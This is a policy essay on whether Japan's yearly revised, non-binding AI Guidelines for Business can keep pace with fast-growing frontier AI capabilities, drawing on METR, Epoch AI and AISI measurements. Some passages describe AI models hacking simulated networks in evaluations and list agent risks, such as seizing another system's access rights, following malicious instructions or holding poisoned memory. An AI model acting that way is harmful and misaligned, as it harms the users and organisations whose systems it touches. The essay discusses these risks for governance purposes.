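# Can Goal-Based, Frequently Revised AI Guidelines Keep Pace with Jumps in Frontier AI Capability?

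## What is a goal-based, agile guideline regime?

A goal-based, agile guideline regime steers a technology mainly through official guidelines that carry no legal penalty. The guidelines state the results companies should achieve, let companies choose how to achieve them, and change often as the technology changes. Japan is the leading example in artificial intelligence. Supporters expect guidelines to adapt faster than law can. Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, are the hardest test of that expectation. These models sometimes make a capability jump, which means their capabilities rise faster than the earlier trend or cross a dangerous threshold between two revisions of the guidelines.

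Japan has two main instruments for governing AI. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024 and have revised since, advise companies on managing the risks of AI. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed in May 2025, creates an AI headquarters in the government and gives companies responsibilities but sets no penalties. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the act as a "basic law", one that mostly sets the direction of government policy.

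The thinking behind both is older than ChatGPT. It comes from a study group at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which produced the reports *Governance Innovation* (2020), *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), and *Agile Governance Update* (2022).

### Goals or measures, binding or not

"Flexible" regulation involves two separate choices, which discussions tend to conflate. The first is whether a rule is goal-based, stating the result to be reached and leaving the means to the regulated party, or prescriptive, stating the exact measure to take. The second is whether the rule is binding law (hard law), which has legal consequences if breached, or a guideline (soft law), which does not. The choices are independent, so there are four combinations, and Japan has examples of all of them.

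The High Pressure Gas Safety Act is binding and prescriptive. In principle, it requires plants to shut down once a year for a safety inspection, whatever their condition. According to METI, the government relaxed this rule in 2017 for sites with modern sensors and advanced risk management. These sites must still carry out inspections, but they may now run for up to eight years without a shutdown.

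Japanese product safety law is an example of binding, goal-based regulation. The standards under the Electrical Appliances and Materials Safety Act used to specify the size, shape and materials of each item. According to METI, the government rewrote them as "performance standards", which state only the safety performance that a product needs. To find out what would satisfy such a standard, manufacturers turn to the Japanese Industrial Standards, technical specifications that the private sector helps to write. These are a reasonable example of non-binding prescription because they give manufacturers something definite to follow, while the law requires only the safety performance.

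Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are non-binding and mostly goal-based. Much of their content, including risk management and transparency, also appears in the European Union's AI Act. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains that the two differ in what triggers enforcement. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system can face enforcement for failing to follow a required process. In Japan, the same process is guidance for companies to consult, and the authorities act under existing laws, such as those on privacy or copyright, once a harmful outcome has occurred.

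| | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | Yearly shutdown under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act | Japanese Industrial Standards used as guidance |
| **Goal-based** | Performance standards under the Electrical Appliances and Materials Safety Act | AI Guidelines for Business |

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. "Manage your risks" and "keep a written risk register" differ only in how specific they are. A statute can leave companies legally free, as the AI Promotion Act largely does, and a guideline can work like law if regulators or customers treat it as compulsory. The distinctions still matter for interpreting the evidence, because Japan and the EU differ in both the legal force and the wording of their rules. If one responds faster, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

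### Why METI thinks fixed rules fall behind

METI's central argument is that a prescriptive rule rests on an unstated assumption about technology. Inspection rules for plants and infrastructure often assume that a person will look at the equipment or tap it with a hammer, but sensors can now monitor it continuously and may pick up faults too slight for a person to notice. In another of METI's examples, Japan's Installment Sales Act limits credit card lending by criteria such as income and household size, although an algorithm may be able to judge a borrower better from purchase histories. Once the assumption fails, the rule burdens conduct that is no longer risky and may miss risky conduct. Rigidity is the tendency of a rule to stay in force after the facts it was written for have changed.

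METI argues that updating a rule is slow partly because companies know far more than the government about what their systems do, so officials learn late that the rule needs changing. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired the study group, adds a reason particular to Japan: lawmakers there want to make and revise laws "without committing any mistakes", which takes time.

Machine learning also makes supervision harder. An inspector could test conventional software once, before release, because its rules would stay the same afterwards. A system that learns from data can behave differently after each update, and nobody can fully predict its behaviour from the code. If inspections are yearly, a fault that appears between them goes undiscovered until the next one. Even repeated testing can fail if the product behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars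 did for about six years before the emissions scandal of 2015.

All this is argument from example. It makes obsolescence plausible without measuring how long a law or a guideline takes to change. Later experience in Japan supports only part of it. Since 2021 the government has been clearing out what it calls "analog regulations", meaning provisions that require visual inspection, periodic checks or a person on site. CSIS reports that by the end of May 2025 it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions on its list, or about 98 percent. That such a list existed at all bears METI out on obsolescence. But the government got through nearly all of it in about four years, which suggests that official rules can change in bulk when a cabinet makes it a priority. (The task was easier than it sounds, since the provisions shared a few recurring requirements, and the count includes administrative circulars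 as well as laws.)

### The agile governance cycle

METI's alternative is agile governance, a continuous cycle of setting goals, watching results, and revising both rules and goals with companies and the public. The name comes from agile software development, in which programmers build, test and revise in short rounds because they expect the requirements to change. The cycle has six steps, illustrated below with an invented bank that offers its customers an AI assistant.

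1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The bank looks at the technology, the market and the existing rules. Its assistant can answer questions but cannot move money, so the main dangers are bad advice and leaked data.
2. **Set goals.** The bank works out whom the assistant affects, what each group stands to gain or lose, and how to balance these interests. It settles on accurate answers and no leaks.
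3. **Design the system.** In METI's usage a "system" includes technology, rules and organisation. Here that might mean a filter on the assistant's output, a policy on customer data, and a team that handles complaints.
4. **Operate it.** The bank monitors the assistant, if possible with real-time data. It tells the people affected what the goals and risks are, and offers a remedy to anyone harmed.
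5. **Evaluate.** The bank checks whether it has met its goals. METI wants outsiders to take part, so users and auditors may have a say.
6. **Revise.** Depending on what it finds, the bank changes either the design or the goals.

The last step contains two loops, and the difference between them matters a great deal for capability jumps. In the inner loop, the goals stay fixed. If the assistant leaks data, the bank redesigns it and tries again, much as in the "plan, do, check, act" routine from quality management. In the outer loop, the bank goes back to the beginning and checks whether conditions have changed so much that the goals need to change too.

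Now suppose an upgrade to the underlying model lets the assistant make transfers on its own. Its answers are still accurate and nothing leaks, so the inner loop detects no problem. Only the outer loop can reveal that the bank needs a new goal about unauthorised payments. A guideline regime has the same weakness on a larger scale. Officials can revise a document every year based on how companies use it and still miss a jump in capability if nobody has rechecked what the newest models can do.

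Governments, companies and communities are each supposed to run their own cycles, at different speeds. METI expects constitutional values to develop slowly and the goals for a particular service to change quickly. Agile software teams usually complete a cycle in one week to one month, but METI says only that a governance cycle "may take longer in general" because it has to involve more kinds of people. The 2022 report adds that goals need to be reviewed periodically or as conditions require. That leaves open who must notice that conditions have changed, and how soon.

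### What Japan took from the model

Under METI's proposal, law sets the minimum goals that every company must meet, and guidelines and standards help companies understand what they must do to meet them. The proposal also allows detailed binding rules where an accident would be extremely serious, such as at nuclear power plants.

Japan's approach to AI began with the guidelines. The Japan Deep Learning Association's *Report on the Session #9* (2021) records a METI official presenting the ministry's interim view that Japan did not need binding rules for AI across all sectors "at the moment", and that existing laws and non-binding guidelines on corporate governance would be enough. Japan's experience with AI guidelines therefore tests a weaker version of the model in the three reports, because the new binding goals meant to back the guidelines were largely missing.

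METI accepts that a law that states only a goal gives officials wide discretion and can leave companies unsure what it forbids. Some will then do too much and others too little, and firms without expert staff will struggle to explain their choices. In the full model, guidelines reduce this uncertainty, and officials can revise them more often than statutes. But METI concedes that guidelines offer "no fundamental solution" to the problem of keeping up with technology, and that they may hinder innovation if companies treat them as binding.

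In the meantime, the regime relies on companies to pursue the aim of the law by their own methods and explain what they did, even where a guideline does not fit or does not exist. How well the regime copes with a surprise therefore depends heavily on what companies do before any official has written about it. Legal theorists have long debated whether a broadly worded goal can guide people through something nobody foresaw.

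### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. METI describes it at length without using the name. Taken alone, the problem seems to call for writing rules sooner and revising them more often.

A second difficulty makes speed less attractive, because regulators who act early must guess at a technology's effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known. Early on, designs are still open and few people depend on them. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested, users have formed habits, and change is slow and expensive.

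Agile governance is meant to avoid this choice by acting early with provisional rules and correcting them as evidence comes in. It makes most sense when mistakes are small and reversible. Correction helps much less if the first clear evidence of a new capability is a disaster, or if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, because later guidelines can't recall those copies.

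### What keeping pace means

A regime keeps pace with a capability jump if companies act on guidance or law that addresses the new capability before that capability is available widely enough to do serious harm. The time from the appearance of the capability to that action is the response lag. It has five parts:

- **noticing:** someone with responsibility for the rules learns that the capability exists;
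- **deciding:** officials conclude that it calls for a response;
- **drafting:** they write the new text and consult on it;
- **publishing:** they approve and issue it, or bring it into force;
- **adoption:** companies change what they do.

A regime can be quick at one of these stages and slow at another. With a guideline, it might take one month to notice a capability, one to decide, two to draft, one to publish and twelve for companies to adopt the measure. With a statute, the same stages might take one, four, eight, three and one. Both have a response lag of 17 months, but the guideline is published after five months and the statute after 16, so comparing only publication dates makes the guideline look more than three times as fast. The figures are made up, but the pattern is realistic enough to worry about because a company can put off a voluntary measure indefinitely, whereas a coming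 legal duty gives it a reason to prepare before the duty applies.

The revision cycle, the time between two published versions of a guideline, is thus an incomplete measure of speed. It is popular because anyone can look up the dates, while noticing and adoption mostly happen inside government offices and companies, where outsiders see little of them. The starting point can also be hard to date, since a developer may know its model's capabilities long before the public or the government does.

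A goal-based regime can shorten the lag without faster drafting if an existing goal already covers the new capability. Officials then have no new text to decide on, draft or publish, but companies still have to notice that the goal applies and act on it. This is the best case for a goal-based regime, and it relies heavily on companies that face no penalty if they get it wrong.

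## How fast do frontier AI capabilities grow, and do they jump?

How quickly officials and companies must respond depends on how much the models improve in the meantime. Three organisations publish relevant measurements: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems; Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. They measure different things and disagree on whether progress is smooth.

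### What the measurements show

METR expresses what a model can do as a length of human work, called its time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success against the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

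A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

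METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

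The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later estimate of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days (about 3.4 to 5.2 months). *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine learning tasks and has a language model estimate the human times, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Overall,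 a doubling time of three and a half to five months seems reasonable.

Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Using data from 1 September 2026, it finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Fourteen points is about the difference between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and o1, from that December. The index has no natural zero, so its growth can't be meaningfully expressed as a doubling time. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the trend predicts a score of 168.8, with a wide 90 percent interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

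AISI runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Ranges are closer than coding tasks or indexes to the danger that worries governments. AISI counts the attack steps each model completes, so a range can measure progress even by models that never finish. Once models complete every step, though, the range cannot measure further improvement, and AISI has to build a harder one.

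### How steady growth produces sudden results

A capability jump can come from a break in the trend, or from steep, steady improvement that carries a model past a threshold where the consequences change abruptly.

Suppose a break-in requires 30 steps and a model has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 percent, the model completes the attack about 4 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, this rises to about 21 percent, at 98 percent to 55 percent, and at 99 percent to 74 percent. Someone who looks only at completed attacks therefore sees the model go from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding, even though it improved gradually at each step.

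This arithmetic was central to an older dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well, such as multi-digit arithmetic. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring made the gains look sudden. Most of the jumps appeared under measures that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for the same answers to arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly.

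Scoring explains many of the sudden gains but probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance began to rise above chance only after prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring that gave partial credit.

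The dispute matters less to regulators than it might seem, because all-or-nothing scoring often describes harm correctly even though it forecasts progress poorly. An attacker who completes all 30 steps of an attack controls the network, but one who completes 28 may get nothing. Smooth progress does give officials a chance of warning. If they track success at each step, they can see a threshold coming while the rate of completed attacks is still close to zero.

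### Has the trend itself broken?

The best evidence for a real break is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's two trend lines differ in slope by a factor of more than two. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was almost five points above the other, a gap equal to around nine months of progress at the old rate, though the uncertainty bands overlap. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found a break on three of the four measures it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to the training behind reasoning models. The same subjects also make up much of what the measures test, so the agreement between the measures is weaker confirmation than it looks.

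After that break, the index rose in a nearly straight line. Thirteen models set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, and none lies much more than two points from the line. Growth on METR's measure has gradually sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that much larger training runs had not brought "any very large jumps". The November 2026 figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days. METR has changed its tasks over time, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests a sudden jump.

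A second break may be under way. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

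Epoch AI's public scores fit METR's conclusion but also suggest that one developer's catching up explains part of it. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 20 points in the 19 months to September 2025 and nearly 16 in the next eight months, a much faster rate. But Anthropic began this period behind OpenAI and ended it barely ahead, so some of the gain was catching up, and progress at the frontier as a whole did not speed up. Any short run of good results calls for similar caution. When models improved sharply in early 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the rise on one kind of task rested on a single data point and might reflect an increase in training computation that developers could not sustain.

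The evidence therefore supports one clear break, in September 2024, and a possible one since late 2025. Most other apparent jumps look like steep growth crossing thresholds. This is better for a guideline regime than frequent breaks would be, because officials can plan for steady growth, though planning is still hard. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast "much too conservative", because METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By November the best models had time horizons of about a work week, near the top of the January range.

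### Two jumps in hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same month, AISI found that it was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Earlier models could carry out only parts of such an attack. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos and described it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. Disclosure usually means somebody has told the software's maker, so the spike is evidence of defensive use as well as of the ability to find vulnerabilities.

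The model also exceeded the range that the tests could measure. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, and the same day added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same problem across the standard tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI's list of scored models does not include Mythos Preview, so the straight line in Epoch's data cannot show whether the model was a leap in general capability, but AISI's result does establish that it crossed a threshold.

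AISI responded by building harder ranges, and models soon solved those too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Going from no successes to success in every completed run in under five months is a step, but it is also what we would expect from steady improvement,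 given the 30-step arithmetic.

The second jump is in who can get hold of such abilities. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

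### How much capability grows during the response lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months and the response lag is *L* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before companies act on the new guidance or law. With a doubling time of four months, it grows 8-fold during a 12-month lag and 64-fold during a 24-month lag. The table uses three doubling times: METR's current 3.6 months, the 4.8 months from the separate machine learning tasks, and seven months, which is close to the historical rate. The 17-month column is the lag of the invented guideline and statute in the previous section.

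| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 17-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2× | 10× | 26× | 102× |
| 4 months | 2.8× | 8× | 19× | 64× |
| 4.8 months | 2.4× | 5.7× | 12× | 32× |
| 7 months | 1.8× | 3.3× | 5.4× | 11× |

Growth is exponential in the lag, so a small error in the doubling time produces a large error over a long lag. Varying the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 percent in either direction gives a 24-month figure between 67 and 170. The figures for short lags are much less sensitive. To keep growth below one doubling at the current rate, the whole response, from noticing to adoption, would have to take less than 3.6 months.

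The time horizon grows 10-fold in a year, but danger does not necessarily grow in proportion. One reason is that the same multiple can reflect a larger or smaller gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases.

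METR's tasks are also tidier than real work because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and need no knowledge of a particular company's systems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use models on their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models do even worse when success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design tests of AI for its own research, it found none of the designs good enough, according to Faisal.

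None of this shows that danger grows more slowly than the horizon. Breaking into a computer system often has a clear point of success, and models do best at tasks of that kind. An attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once. Danger also depends on factors the horizon doesn't measure, including who has access, whether safeguards work, and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Near a threshold, danger may rise steeply while the horizon grows by half, then stay level while the horizon doubles several times. The formula is best read as measuring how outdated officials' understanding of the technology will be when their response takes effect.

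### How long before open models catch up

A new capability usually appears first in models from a handful of companies that keep their weights private. At that stage, a government can influence how the capability is used through those companies, which can restrict who uses the model, refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, those controls no longer suffice, because users can run their own copies and strip out the safeguards.

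AISI has measured this interval for hacking. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap seems to be narrower for hacking than for general ability. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 arrived about seven months after the first closed model to reach its score, and DeepSeek V4-Pro more than eight months after, but the scores are too imprecise to be certain that the gap differs between hacking and general ability.

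Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly fits the pattern. Its weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models' published results come from different tests, so they do not prove that K3.1 Pro had caught up, but it was clearly much closer to Mythos Preview than its predecessor was. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, counting from AISI's announcement, open models that can solve something like Zero Energy should appear between April and July 2027. They could come sooner, because GPT-6 Astra had the ability before AISI published the result.

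Governments can sometimes assess a new open model quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, one week after Moonshot released the model. Testing therefore took only a small part of the four to seven months available. The remaining stages of the response are slower, and they must finish within the same period for guidance to reach the leading laboratories while they alone hold the capability. A regime with a 17-month lag would finish 10 to 13 months too late.

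## How quickly has Japan revised its AI guidelines?

Japan has published a substantially new version of its AI Guidelines for Business about once a year since the first appeared in April 2024. Each revision takes about five and a half months, and the ministries' published schedule shows no steps for the rest of the year. Guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, has taken longer than the yearly revisions suggest. Experts asked for it in the 2024–25 review, and the ministries plan to publish an organised set of measures in March 2027.

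### From three guidelines to one

Before 2024, companies had three separate documents to consult. In 2017, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published guidelines on developing AI, and in 2019 it published guidelines on using it. In 2021, METI added guidelines on putting AI principles into practice inside a company, which it revised in January 2022. The timeline in *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)*, by METI's Iino (2024), shows no revised edition of either MIC document, so the 2017 text apparently stood unchanged for almost seven years.

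The two ministries began merging the three documents after May 2023, when the government's AI Strategy Council published an interim list of AI policy issues. Their *Outline of the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)* (2024) records a draft in December, public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and publication on 19 April. Publication came a few weeks later than the March date in MIC's *Outline of the Draft AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), and almost 17 months after the release of ChatGPT. But the ministries were replacing three documents at once and incorporating the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on advanced AI.

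The table shows the whole sequence. The dates from 2024 onwards come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Updated AI Guidelines for Business Due Next March* (2026).

| Document | Published | Time since previous document | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development guidelines (MIC) | July 2017 | – | Principles for developers |
| Utilisation guidelines (MIC) | August 2019 | 25 months | Principles for using AI |
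| Governance guidelines (METI) | July 2021 | 23 months | Goals and invented examples for managing AI in a company |
| Governance guidelines 1.1 | January 2022 | 6 months | Revised edition |
| AI Guidelines for Business 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | 27 months | Merger of the three guidelines, with ten common principles and separate parts for developers, providers and users |
| Version 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | 7 months | Interim update |
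| Version 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | 4 months | Classification of risks; contracts and liability; more on generative AI, including code generation |
| Version 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | 12 months | Definitions, risks and first measures for AI agents and "physical AI" (AI that acts through robots and other machines); clearer roles for developers and providers |
| Next version | Late March 2027 (planned) | 12 months | Organised measures for agents and physical AI; shorter introduction; case studies in a separate volume |

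Not counting the interim update, version 1.01, Japan has revised its AI guidelines about once a year since version 1.0. The gaps were 11 and 12 months, and the next revision is planned for 12 months after the last. Including version 1.01 gives gaps of 7, 4 and 12 months, which misleadingly suggests that the ministries have slowed down as AI has sped up.

The ministries have become less flexible about when they update the guidelines. METI's Nagano, in *Latest Developments in AI Governance Policy*, put the frequency of updates at about once or twice a year, with no fixed interval. For the 2025–26 round, MIC's *Activities in Fiscal 2025* (2026) ruled out an interim update and put all the changes into one version at the end of the fiscal year (31 March).

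### One revision, step by step

Each ministry has its own panel of experts. MIC's has about 30 members, including academics, lawyers, consumer representatives and staff from companies such as Google, Microsoft and NEC. A senior council above it approves important decisions. In 2025–26, MIC's panel dealt with new technology and risks, while METI's dealt with the roles of different companies and the definitions of ambiguous terms.

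| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | Ministries publish version 1.1 | – |
| 15 October 2025 | MIC asks experts for written comments; survey of companies opens | 201 |
| 20 November 2025 | METI's panel meets | 36 |
| 2 December 2025 | MIC's panel discusses what to change | 12 |
| 16 February 2026 | MIC's panel discusses the draft | 76 |
| 12 March 2026 | MIC's panel and council discuss the final draft together | 24 |
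| 31 March 2026 | Ministries publish version 1.2 | 19 |

The request for comments ran until the end of October, and the survey of members of five industry associations ran until 7 November. Officials used the answers to prepare a list of issues and some sample wording for the December meeting. They then took 76 days to turn these into a full draft, the longest step after work began. The minutes of the February meeting, MIC's *AI Governance Study Group, 29th Meeting* (2026), report that officials took account of more than 150 comments under six headings in the draft.

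By February there was little room for big changes. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN wanted the text to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and an official replied that a note could be added. At their March meeting, the experts left the final wording to their two chairs. The ministries then cleared the text with the rest of the government and published it 19 days after the meeting.

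The ministries could therefore have published much sooner if they had started sooner. MIC didn't ask its experts for comments until 201 of the 368 days between versions 1.1 and 1.2 had passed. Officials may have done preparatory work in those months, and the Diet was also passing the AI Promotion Act, but the scheduled revision took only 167 days. The current round also began after a long gap. The ministries opened their survey on 7 October 2026, and MIC's panel first met on 30 October, seven months after version 1.2.

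How long the guidelines take to cover a new capability depends on when it appears. Suppose officials can add a new topic only if they know about it by the December meeting. A capability that appears the day before the meeting would reach the published text in about four months, while one that appears the day after would take about 16. If capabilities are equally likely to appear at any time of year, the average delay is ten months, and companies still have to act on the text after that. Officials could make an exception for something urgent, but the footnote offered to Nakagawa suggests that late additions tend to be small.

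The timing was especially unlucky in 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview one week after the ministries published version 1.2 of the guidelines. The next version is scheduled for almost a year after that announcement. Open models have recently taken less time than that to catch up with closed ones at hacking.

The ministries also produce specialised documents, which can fill gaps between editions of the main guidelines. METI issued a checklist for AI contracts in February 2025 without waiting for version 1.1, and MIC was consulting the public on a separate technical guideline about AI security while the experts were revising the main text. Japan therefore issues AI guidance more often than the interval between versions of the main guidelines suggests.

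### How the guidelines caught up with AI agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The following month, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software. They were among the first widely used agents from leading developers, though other agents came earlier.

Japan's experts noticed the trend early. MIC and METI's *Fiscal 2024 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025), which summarizes the 2024–25 review, lists a request to cover agents among the main comments from panel members. The ministries agreed to add content on agents to version 1.1.

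Version 1.1 added very little about agents. It did not define the term, mentioned higher productivity as the only benefit, and warned in a footnote that agents might make some existing risks more complex and serious, according to MIC's *Issues for Updating the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025). The passages were so easy to miss that one panel member complained in October 2025 that the term did not appear in the guidelines at all.

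Many members made the same request that autumn. At METI's November meeting, experts pointed out that nobody had clearly divided responsibility between agents and the people using them. One thought the guidelines still reflected older machine learning, while companies were now interested in agents. In December, MIC proposed defining an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve particular goals. Its paper also listed about a dozen risks, such as an agent taking over another system's access rights or storing false information in its memory. It divided possible countermeasures among developers, providers (companies that build AI into products and services) and business users.

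MIC's *AI Governance Study Group, 28th Meeting* (2025) records the discussion that followed, which shows why officials could not simply publish this first attempt. Atsushi Yamada of IBM pointed out that the list had no clear place for an agent that orders the wrong item by mistake, which he expected to be the most common problem. Koichi Takagi of the telecoms company KDDI objected that the table assigned only to developers some jobs that providers also needed to do, such as guarding against malicious instructions. The legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka noted that "human approval" means different things for a provider, who has to make approval possible, and a user, who has to give it. A quicker process might have missed these substantial corrections.

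Version 1.2 adopted the definition and described risks such as unintended actions and new routes for attackers. MIC and METI's *Fiscal 2025 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) shows that the ministries added the first measures to existing lists of advice for each type of company. Under these measures, providers should build in human judgment and limit an agent's permissions, and users should regularly check what it has done. The ministries largely postponed "agentic AI", their term for several agents working together, giving it a footnote and leaving its definition and risks to later years. At the March meeting, the council's chair, Osamu Sudo, warned that agentic AI would demand a serious response before the end of 2026.

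Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that in October 2026 the ministries' own secretariat called the text on agents "basic" and not systematically organised, because officials had added it to advice written for earlier kinds of AI. The secretariat proposed measures in six categories, with separate entries for developers, providers and users. For example, to stop an agent that misbehaves, the developer would build in a "circuit breaker", the provider would monitor the whole service, and the user would decide in advance who shuts it down and how. The new list is more detailed than the December 2025 table, but that table had already divided the work among the same three groups almost eleven months earlier.

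Companies waited about 14 months after the release of Operator for a definition and first measures. If the ministries keep to their timetable, companies will have waited about 26 months for organised guidance. Officials noticed the issue quickly. Most of the delay came afterwards, when they put off the substance for two annual rounds in a row.

Some guidance did cover agents during those twenty-six months. The ten common principles, which include safety and security, already applied to them, and version 1.2 offered useful, if badly arranged, advice. Early agents also made many mistakes, and detailed rules in March 2025 would have been based on very little experience. But the delay also affects other documents. The Digital Agency, which writes the government's rules for its own use of generative AI, told the October meeting that it would consider adopting the new text on agents once the guidelines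 change.

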